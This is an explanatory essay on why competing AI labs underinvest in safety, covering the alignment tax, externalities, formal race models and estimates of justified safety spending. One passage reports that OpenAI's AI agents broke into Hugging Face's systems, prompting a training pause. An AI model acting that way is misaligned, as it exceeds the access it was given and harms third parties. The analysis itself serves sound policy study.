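# Why a single AI lab struggles to give up capability for safety, and whether state ownership would help

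## Who pays for safety and who benefits

A frontier lab is a company or institute that develops the most capable general AI systems of its time. In 2026 the best-known ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which compete with one another for customers, researchers and investors. Making an AI system safer usually requires its developer to spend time or computing power, or to give up features or performance. The developer bears these losses itself, while much of the benefit, a lower chance of disaster, goes to people who neither own the company nor buy from it. By ordinary economic reasoning, such a company will invest too little in safety. People who accept this reasoning still disagree about how large the shortfall is and what would fix it. The two main proposals are a common rule, which would limit every competing lab at once, and state ownership, which would give a government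 control of a developer through anything from a controlling share to full nationalization.

Much of the literature calls the developer's loss the alignment tax or safety tax. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned (reliably doing what its developers intend), relative to unaligned AI. "Capability penalty" is a slightly broader term for any performance, speed of progress, features or sales a developer loses by making a system safer. The encyclopedia-style entry *alignment tax* on LessWrong, a related site, describes the two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, but at the maximum tax the safe version does nothing useful, so the choice is between an unsafe system and none. The actual tax is presumably somewhere between these extremes.

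### What a lab gives up

Delay is the easiest penalty to see. A lab can hold back a finished model for more testing, or it can stop training the next one. OpenAI paused training of its next model in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the pause, and later said the industry may have to "pace" development. Pacing here means deliberately developing more slowly than is technically possible so that safety work can catch up.

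How much a company loses by delaying a release for safety depends on how much it would gain by being first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual advantages of being early. An early company can secure scarce chips, data and researchers, and its customers may find it troublesome to switch later. The paper also acknowledges that latecomers sometimes do better, since they can build on the leader's research and know more about the market. If that is true of AI, a company loses little by delaying. Anthropic's description of its own business suggests that it would lose more. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, as summarized in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), the company attributes its customers' usage, and therefore its revenue, to new models, and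 describes a continuous run of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier.

A lab can also move computing power to safety work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides a lab's computing power among serving customers, research into stronger models and safety research. All three run on the same chips, so giving more to one leaves less for the rest. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic put safety's share at about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026. Safeguards on finished products use the same supply of computing power. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that the filters that screen users' requests and a model's answers need computing power of their own.

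The third form is restricting features and access. Askell and colleagues give the examples of limiting the speed of self-driving cars, which sacrifices performance, and refusing to build a certain kind of facial recognition, which sacrifices revenue. AI developers have written similar restrictions into their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model proves dangerous. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta commits not to release a model that it rates a high risk, and the Korean company Naver may open a risky system only to authorized users.

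The capability a lab gives up for safety is least visible when the lab knows about a training method and chooses not to use it. Nobody outside the lab sees the model it decided not to train, so the loss is hard to measure. For example, a model might learn faster if it reasoned in internal numbers instead of in sentences that people can read. A lab that insists on readable sentences keeps a way of checking the model but gives up the speed. Leaving material out of the training data is a milder case. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, but it could plausibly also make a model less useful to a legitimate biologist. They also report that design methods meant to give firmer assurance about a model's behavior rarely perform as well as the alternatives.

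### Where the costs and benefits fall

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Askell and colleagues give the example of a court that buys a biased program for assessing defendants before trial, which harms the defendants much more than the court. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to catastrophic risk, arguing that firms keep the gains from frontier development but do not price that risk into their decisions to release and scale up models.

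A public good is something that everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A low chance of an AI disaster fits this definition well. A lab that lowers the chance protects its rivals' customers, and people who have never used AI, just as much as its own shareholders. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that each company has some reason to wait for the others to pay, because it pays for its own safety measures but can't capture all the benefits.

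In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each participant gains by not holding back. Several labs might all prefer an industry in which everyone tests new models for six months, yet each can improve its competitive position by cutting its own testing to three. If they all do this, they end up ranked roughly as they were before, but with riskier systems.

Competition alone does not explain why an AI lab struggles to give up capability for safety. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues ask why they do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers together make it expensive to sell a dangerous drug. These pressures look weaker for AI, and liability in particular is limited when the damage exceeds what a company could pay.

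### The part of safety that customers buy

Customers will pay for much of AI safety. A business, for example, will pay more for a chatbot that is reliable and makes few errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this market with one company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Its example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each mistake costs the agency money, so an agency with fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes sales from the others. In this model, competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit.

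The model's supplier, the closest thing in Tsoy's setup to a frontier lab, may spend too little on safety because the fees it negotiates return only part of the value that its safety work creates for others. Tsoy assumes that additional safety training never makes the model less useful, and he leaves out catastrophic risks. His analysis is therefore evidence about spending to prevent everyday errors, but offers little evidence about giving up capability to prevent a disaster.

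Buyers have much less reason to pay for the second kind of safety, which protects everyone, and better information would not change that. Even a customer who knew exactly how much each lab added to the risk of catastrophe would get almost no personal protection by choosing the careful one, since a disaster caused by the careless lab would still reach them. The argument that labs provide too little safety therefore applies in full only to this second kind.

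The same measure often has both commercial and safety benefits. Training a model to stay within its instructions makes it a better product and may also make it less likely to escape control. Labs also share a reputation to some extent. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Each lab therefore has a commercial interest in avoiding accidents at its rivals as well as its own. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that it believes "the market will reward" safe systems, though Wang and Soni report that it calls the returns on its safety spending unclear.

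### An invented example

Suppose that a delay would cost a lab's owners $3 billion in profit and cut the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage point, or one in a thousand. In a disaster, the owners would lose their $1 trillion company and everyone else would lose $50 trillion. The delay therefore reduces expected losses by $1 billion for the owners and $50 billion for everyone else. The total benefit of $51 billion far exceeds the $3 billion cost, but the owners bear all of the cost and get only $1 billion of the benefit, so they lose $2 billion by delaying.

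A lab that considers only its own finances accepts a penalty when its stake multiplied by the reduction in risk exceeds the profit it gives up. This lab would pay at most $1 billion for the delay, while everyone together should be willing to pay up to $51 billion.

The example's $1 trillion stake is about right for a real lab. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic is expected to be worth more than that, and The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* gives $2 trillion as the valuation for the share sale. The lab in the example would still decline to delay with a $2 trillion stake, but above $3 trillion it would delay out of pure self-interest. Economists call parties a "privileged group" when their own stake is large enough that they will provide a public good whatever others do, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states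 may sometimes be in that position. A lab's true stake may also exceed its market value, because its owners and staff would be among the victims of a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the disaster strikes every competitor as well as outsiders.

The example leaves out people who would have benefited from having the model sooner. The delay would do more harm than good overall only if they lost more than $48 billion, which is possible if the delay is long and the system is very useful. The example also treats the reduction in risk as known. A real lab can estimate the lost profit fairly well, but nobody can yet measure a change of 0.1 percentage point in the chance of a disaster, and a manager will find it easier to defend the figure that appears in the accounts.

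The first of two more important complications is that part of the $3 billion goes to rivals, because customers who cannot buy the delayed model buy another one. Suppose two rival labs of the same size gain $1 billion each and only the remaining $1 billion is lost. The delay then costs the world $1 billion instead of $3 billion, which strengthens the case for it, but the lab still loses the full $3 billion.

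If all three labs delay, these transfers cancel out and each loses only $1 billion. If each delay cuts the risk by the same 0.1 point, the combined cut is worth $3 billion to each lab, and each ends up $2 billion ahead. The table gives one lab's result, in billions of dollars, for each choice the other two might make.

| Other labs that delay | This lab delays | This lab carries on |
|---|---|---|
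| Neither | −2 | 0 |
| One | 0 | +2 |
| Both | +2 | +4 |

In every row, a lab is $2 billion better off carrying on than delaying, even though all three labs would rather everyone delayed than nobody did. The −2 is what a lab loses by delaying alone, with no assurance that its rivals will delay too. Gan separates two forces at work here. The contest is the part of competition in which a lab wins customers or leadership from rivals by arriving earlier. The hazard externality is the part of the disaster risk created by one lab's speed that falls on others.

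The second complication is that a delay reduces the risk by less if rivals use the extra months to build the same dangerous system. If half the reduction disappears, the delay is worth $0.5 billion to the lab and $25 billion to everyone else. If all of it disappears, the delay is worth nothing to anyone. Anthropic's prospectus warns that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures and so may leave risks that Anthropic's own measures cannot fully remove, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Not all formal models of the race predict that rivals will cancel out a delay. In Gan's model, rivals slow down too, though only part of the way. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that a sufficiently dangerous race can lead selfish firms to hold back together.

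### Paying the penalty or shrinking it

In a 2020 talk cited on the EA Forum, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two responses to the alignment tax. One is to get developers to accept the tax, either by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that are already easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

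In the invented example, delaying would cost the lab $2 billion more than it would gain. A government could pay the difference, or the lab's owners could care enough about other people to absorb it. A rule that made all labs wait would also close the gap, because the lab would no longer lose $2 billion in sales to its rivals. Another option is to shrink the penalty. If the lab could get the same cut in risk for less than $1 billion, it would do so unprompted.

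That second response still faces the incentive problem, because someone has to pay for the research that makes safety cheaper, and rivals can use the results once they are published. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research has early costs and benefits that spill over to others, so the market probably supplies too little of it. Public grants are the standard answer. Sharing the research also carries a risk, because some safety advances make systems more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues point out.

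How much of this is needed depends on which of two claims is true. The strong claim is that no lab can accept any loss of capability. Wang and Soni cite analysts and experts who make a version of this claim, saying that no leading lab would slow down if that risked giving rivals an advantage. The weak claim is that labs will accept a smaller loss than society would want.

The externality argument supports only the weak claim, since even the selfish lab in the example would give up $1 billion. The strong claim also requires small losses to grow, so that a lab that falls slightly behind loses customers, then investors, then its place at the frontier. Large debt-like obligations make this more plausible because a company that has them depends on continued growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. But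 he also counts $131 billion on hand, enough to cover a $3 billion loss many times over. He interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

A single lab that knowingly took an uncompensated loss would refute the strong claim. OpenAI's training pause is a possible, though imperfect, example, because its agents had just broken into another firm, which gave it commercial reasons to pause and investigate. The weak claim is harder to refute because it is about how much labs give up. A lab could give up $1 billion for safety every year and still reject a delay that would cost it $3 billion and benefit the world by $51 billion.

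## The case that competition stops one lab from slowing alone

People who doubt that one lab can slow down alone mainly argue that its rivals may take its customers and build the same dangerous system anyway. Researchers have modeled this argument formally since at least 2013. Their models show which assumptions the conclusion needs and how much safer the world would be if one lab slowed anyway, but they don't measure the real industry.

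### Buying speed with safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). It then picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

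The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which has probability 1/n with n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If the formula gives 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

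With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. More rivals make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI, but it gains just as much from cutting corners. Lower enmity makes the race safer. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams take full precautions, and the risk with five teams falls to 60%.

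Extra teams make the race safer if each team knows its own capability but not the others', and capability matters much more than precautions. Only weak teams skimp on precautions in this situation, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many opponents.

Information about the race usually makes it more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ equal to 2, the formulas give a risk of zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

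Armstrong and colleagues only work out what happens when all the teams choose freely, but their model can also be used to work out what happens when one team commits itself to safety. With two teams again, and μ and e equal to 1, one team might take full precautions while its rival's safety level stays at 0.5. The careful team's chance of winning then falls from 50% to 12.5%, while the risk of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%. But in this simple model, restraint by one team fails only if the rival doesn't know about the commitment or doesn't believe it. A rival that knows about it and believes it does best by raising its own safety level to about 0.82, which cuts the risk to 12% and leaves the careful team better off than in the original race.

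### Races without a finish line

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race ends when somebody wins. Askell and colleagues think AI development may instead be a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of one another. Companies in such a race still have a reason to hurry, but a company with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model where all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level also rises with the size of its lead. If this is right, the pressure is greatest among labs that are almost level.

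Askell and colleagues describe responsible development as a collective action problem and list five conditions that make cooperation easier: companies trust one another, all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates, a company loses little if it cooperates while others don't, a company gains little by cheating, and everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates. A lab that slows down alone is relying mainly on the third condition, that its loss will be small. In the invented example of three labs, that loss was $2 billion.

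The paper mostly assumes that companies care only about profit. Its authors don't believe this, but they use the assumption to study a bad case. They warn that it can be self-fulfilling, because expecting companies to behave selfishly may help make them do so.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of that total into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause disaster when it arrives.

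In the model, there is also a critical number of firms above which a firm expects to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, but races anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. This would explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology.

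Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many.

### The price of one month

Gan puts numbers on the contest for leadership and the hazard externality, the two forces that separate a lab's interest from the industry's. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on research into stronger models. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A disaster at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Without a disaster, every lab keeps a valuable business, and one also wins a prize that represents commercial leadership.

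Delay makes the takeoff safer by giving safety research more time to reduce the danger of every later model. But delay also means living longer with models that are already somewhat dangerous. Gan calls the net benefit of one more month of delay the value of a month, measured as the reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the sum of each month's danger. A value of 1% means the month lowers this sum by 0.01. For comparison, a 75% chance of disaster corresponds to a sum of about 1.39.

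A lab's hurdle is the smallest reduction in the hazard that would make another month of delay worthwhile to it. A lab with a hurdle of 2% will wait another month only if doing so would cut the hazard by at least 2%.

A lab's hurdle depends on what it gains by arriving a month earlier. Money is worth more when it comes sooner, and Gan puts this gain at r = 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. Arriving earlier also improves the lab's chance of winning the prize, by an amount that depends on the contest sensitivity, κ (kappa). At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. With N labs and a prize that makes up a share π (pi) of everything the industry stands to gain, the better chance is worth κ(N−1)π/N a month. For three labs and a prize share of one half, this is 2.5%, so the lab gains 2.75% in total from each month it saves.

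When one of three labs waits a month, the industry's hazard falls by only a third of the value of a month, because that lab produces a third of the hazard. The lab ignores the benefit to the other two, so it waits only if a third of the value of a month is at least 2.75%, which puts the full value at 8.25% or more. With N labs, the value of a month must be at least Nr + κ(N−1)π.

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | With three labs, per month |
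|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25% |
| Hazard externality | (N−1)r | 0.50% |
| Contest | κ(N−1)π | 7.5% |
| Total for a racing lab | Nr + κ(N−1)π | about 8.3% |
| Total under a common rule | r | 0.25% |

Under a common rule, all three labs arrive together. One of them will win the prize however late they arrive, so delay no longer lowers any lab's chance of winning. They also all reduce their hazard at the same time. The only remaining drawback is that the money comes later, so the hurdle is 0.25%, about one thirty-third of a racing lab's.

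This difference has large effects in the model. Racing labs spend half their computing power on research, complete the takeoff in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The common rule that suits the three labs best cuts research to 0.06% of computing power, stretches the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. That would nearly halt research, and a government might not want to go so far. If the rule can add at most 12 months to the takeoff, the lowest possible risk is 47%.

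Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' joint profit, so the 6% figure is also not an estimate of what would be best for the world. The rule leaves out what the public would lose in a disaster, which would favor going even slower, and what customers would gain from having better AI sooner, which would favor going faster.

Like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan finds that more labs make the race more intense. The hurdle is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four, and the research share rises from 11% to 50% to the maximum of 95%. These figures assume that adding a lab does not add danger. If every new lab brings its own hazard, each lab may spend less on research as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

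In the model, better safety research lowers the risk, but racing labs offset part of the gain by speeding up. If safety research taught the labs 25% more each month and they kept their speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise research from 50% to 61% of computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%. Shrinking the capability penalty is still worthwhile in this model.

### When one lab slows down

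Gan then holds one lab to a lower research share and lets its two rivals respond. The table compares the result with a rule that holds all three to the same share. Without restraint, all three spend 50% on research and the risk is 75%.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
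| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one lab almost stops, the risk falls by 18 percentage points. About 14 of those points come from nearly eliminating that lab's own third of the hazard, and only about 4 come from its rivals slowing down. The rivals cut research from 50% to 35%, but this delays them by only about two months, because their computing power grows each month and AI speeds up the research.

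Gan's formulas also imply that, at 0.06%, the restrained lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise from 25% to 43%, but the lab's expected payoff would still drop by roughly a fifth, so a profit-seeking lab would not choose this restraint.

A milder slowdown would hurt a lab much less. A lab that cut research from 50% to 10% would finish about ten months after its rivals, and its chance of the prize would fall to around 19%. But the risk of disaster would also fall, from 75% to 68%. On these numbers, that small gain in safety would make up for nearly all of the loss, so the expected payoff to the lab's owners would barely change. This fits the weaker claim, that labs accept smaller losses than society would want, better than the claim that they can accept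 none.

The result depends heavily on how rivals respond. According to the University of Chicago article, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down a little if the prize is large compared with the business that every lab keeps, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these two cases, where a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. Nobody has measured which side of the boundary the real industry is on.

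A commitment also has to be believable. If three labs promised to keep to the 0.06% share, each would profit by secretly going faster, because the value of a month at that share is far below the racing hurdle. Rivals know that a lab slowing down alone has the same temptation.

### Publishing every finding

One arrangement in Gan's model removes both the contest and the hazard externality without limiting research. Every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable, so all the labs work from the same knowledge and reach each stage together.

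No lab can get ahead in this situation, so speed doesn't improve anyone's chance of winning the prize. The hazard externality also disappears. With three labs, a lab that does more research moves the shared frontier only a third as much as it would have moved its own, so it gets only a third of the benefit of arriving sooner. It also counts a third of the extra hazard, as before. Since the benefit and the hazard have shrunk by the same factor, the lab compares the full value of a month with the discount rate, as it would under a common rule. Average research falls to the same 0.06%.

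Actual releases of AI models and research are very different from this arrangement. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, which brings back part of the contest. Labs that keep some of their research private have a reason to speed up that part. Foreign rivals can also use what labs publish, an effect Gan leaves out. The arrangement also has the same weakness as a voluntary delay, because a lab that published everything while its rivals published nothing would help them overtake it.

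The result is consistent with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous, because the labs learn different things in the two models. In the 2013 model they learn who is ahead, so they know when to take risks, whereas in Gan's model they learn how to build what the leader has built, so nobody stays ahead. Publishing benchmark scores while keeping methods secret would be closer to the dangerous case in the 2013 model.

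### How much depends on the assumptions

The 75% risk, the 18-month takeoff and the number of labs all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan treats the 75% as the upper end of a range, not as a personal forecast.

Gan also does not measure the strength of the contest, κ, but assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and chooses the κ that produces this result. At that speed, a month is worth 8.3%. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 percentage points of that, so the contest must account for the remaining 7.5. The calculation shows that if the danger were really this great, labs would race this fast only if being early brought a very large reward. It does not prove that competition among AI labs is intense, since labs might also race because they think the danger is much smaller.

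Gan therefore repeats the exercise with a 25% risk. A racing lab's hurdle is then 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule, rather than 33 times. A common rule still lowers the risk substantially, from 25% to 3.8%, but the contest explains less of that reduction.

How much the contest explains also depends on the order of the calculation. At a 75% risk, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it causes, the risk falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. Neither order is the correct one, because the two forces multiply each other. Averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the gap to the contest at the higher risk and 44% at the lower one.

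Below a risk of about 12%, the explanation fails because no value of κ makes labs choose a 50% research share. Discounting and the hazard externality alone would make them go faster than that. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though the surveys do not ask about a full-speed takeoff, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a lab whose leaders believed the risk was 5% would have reason to hurry even without fear of losing to a rival, so ending the competition would not be enough to slow it down.

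The model also simplifies by assuming that each lab picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, so a lab can't slow down first and speed up again if its rivals fail to follow. The payoff leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff. A lab that lost customers would lose more by slowing down than the model implies, although it could also use the computing power it saved to serve more of them.

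### Why a shared disaster may not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that in some races, competitors do not become more careful as the possible disaster gets worse. It models two competitors, each deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI before the other does. They mainly represent the United States and China, but the author expects the central result to hold for more players, including companies.

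In an invented example, deploying the system costs $100 billion, and there is a 90% chance that it is safe. If it is safe, the winner gets $500 billion and the other competitor gets nothing. If it is unsafe, each of them loses $10 trillion, so the expected loss from a disaster is $1 trillion each.

A competitor that deploys first can expect to gain $450 billion from the prize, invest $100 billion and lose $1 trillion from a possible disaster, for a net loss of $650 billion. If it lets the other deploy, it has no chance of the prize and still bears the expected $1 trillion loss. It therefore deploys, although it would be better off if nobody did. Making the disaster twice as bad would not change this decision, because the expected loss from the disaster is the same whichever competitor deploys.

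With these numbers, a competitor deploys whenever the prize is worth more than about $111 billion, but deployment is profitable on average only when the prize is worth more than about $1.2 trillion. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the damage doubles to $20 trillion each, the lower limit stays the same and the upper one rises to $2.3 trillion. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which competitors deploy at an expected loss.

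Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to stay at peace, as long as its opponent also fears retaliation. The damage from a nuclear war is then a reason only against attacking, and greater damage makes an attack less attractive. In the AI race as the paper describes it, waiting does not give this protection.

A lab that believes it is more careful than its rivals has an even stronger reason to hurry. Suppose a lab thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe but its rival's only 80%. The expected loss if the rival deploys is then $2 trillion, twice as much as before. The size of the disaster no longer cancels out, so the worse the disaster would be, the sooner the lab wants to deploy. The paper calls this incentive the "saviour premium" and attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If each of them believes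 the others are less careful, they will all speed up, even though they cannot all be right.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, and that its system will be just as dangerous as if the lab had gone first. If the rival would use the extra months for testing, or would also prefer to wait, then waiting lowers the expected loss and the disaster term no longer cancels. The paper acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a different result for competitors who choose whether to cooperate before a race begins. In their model, both can reliably hold back if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. The paper replies that the race has already begun and that each side now takes the other's progress for granted.

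The labs in Gan's model do respond to danger, because each produces part of the total hazard and can reduce it by slowing down. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also respond to danger. The disagreement is largely about whether a lab's delay would change what its rivals release or only who releases it first, which a lab could try to find out.

### How much safety society would buy

If competition makes labs underspend on safety, measuring the shortfall requires an estimate of how much spending is justified. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on preventing a death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of gross domestic product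 (GDP) a year, if the money removed the risk.

Jones points to the Covid-19 pandemic as a comparison. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think advanced AI poses at least as great a risk over the next decade.

Spending may not remove much of the risk, so Jones also builds a model in which its effectiveness varies. In most cases, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even with no weight given to future generations. That is more than $310 billion a year for the United States, and the best amount exceeds 20% of GDP in some of his scenarios (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

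*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title refers to the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, uses a different method and reaches a higher minimum. It estimates what a government that cared only about its people's welfare would give up to be safe from AI. Even with the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is skeptical of such dangers, that government would give up at least 10% of all consumption every year. The two estimates differ so much because they depend on how one values lives and future growth.

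Actual spending appears to be far lower. DT Next's *Future-proofing* cites Stephen McAleese's estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing these risks in one year, apparently 2024. That is about 0.03% of what Jones says could be justified. The estimate is probably out of date. Anthropic alone may well spend more than $100 million if it still gives safety about 6% of its research computing power. But spending would have to be thousands of times that estimate to reach Jones's figure.

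This gap does not prove that competition is the cause. Governments are not under the same commercial pressure, and they too could have paid for much more safety research. It is also unclear whether researchers could use $310 billion a year well, and Jones's calculation covers spending, not delay. Still, the figures make it implausible that one company could provide all the safety that society should want. Anthropic's $131 billion on hand would cover less than half a year of Jones's minimum for the United States.

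## The case that labs can restrain themselves for their own profit

Two arguments suggest that a profit-seeking lab might voluntarily give up some capability for safety. The first is that a disaster would end every lab's profits, so rivals who fear one may all hold back without any agreement. The second is that customers pay more for safe systems, so some safety costs a lab nothing on balance. Fear of disaster restrains a lab only if its rivals slow down too or the danger is very high, but it can sell safety whatever they do.

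### A race against a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutional readiness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. While either firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold.

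Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit rises by α for each unit of capability it adds and falls by β for each unit its rival adds. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If they pace, they both move along the threshold at speed g. Their profits grow at rate g(α − β) and they face no danger, so each firm is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) dollars per dollar of current profit flow.

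If they race, their profits grow at the faster rate of α − β, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger along this path in one number, the effective hazard, λ (lambda). It is the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the actual, possibly rising hazard does. A constant hazard works like extra discounting, so racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

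r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up when both slow from full speed to g. They earn more by pacing if the danger they avoid is greater than that growth.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3, g is 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9. The firms lose 0.5 of growth by pacing, which is less than the hazard, so the condition holds. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.400, to each firm and racing is worth 1/2.9, or 0.345, so each is 16% better off if both pace than if both race.

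### Why both might race anyway

If this condition is met and each firm can see the other's progress, pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. But racing is also an equilibrium in the same example, so whether the firms pace depends on what each expects the other to do.

A firm that slows from full speed to half speed loses (1 − g)α, or 1, of profit growth. If its rival also slows, the firm recovers 0.5, because the rival's slower progress takes less of its business. Slowing together therefore costs the firm 0.5 and removes a hazard of 0.9, but slowing alone costs 1, which is too much.

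The paper considers a firm that has just reached the threshold with a small lead of 0.1. Racing on is worth 0.345 to the leader. If it paces instead, the rival catches up. The leader then gets 0.340 if the rival races on, because it has to race too, or 0.370 by the paper's formulas if both firms pace. These payoffs imply that the leader should pace if it sees more than about a one-in-six chance that the rival will do the same. With a lead twice as large, it would need roughly even odds, since it would have more to lose. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, by contrast, a bigger lead made the leader more careful, because it could take precautions and still win.

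The cost of slowing together and the cost of slowing alone divide the possible levels of danger into three regions.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | No | Yes |

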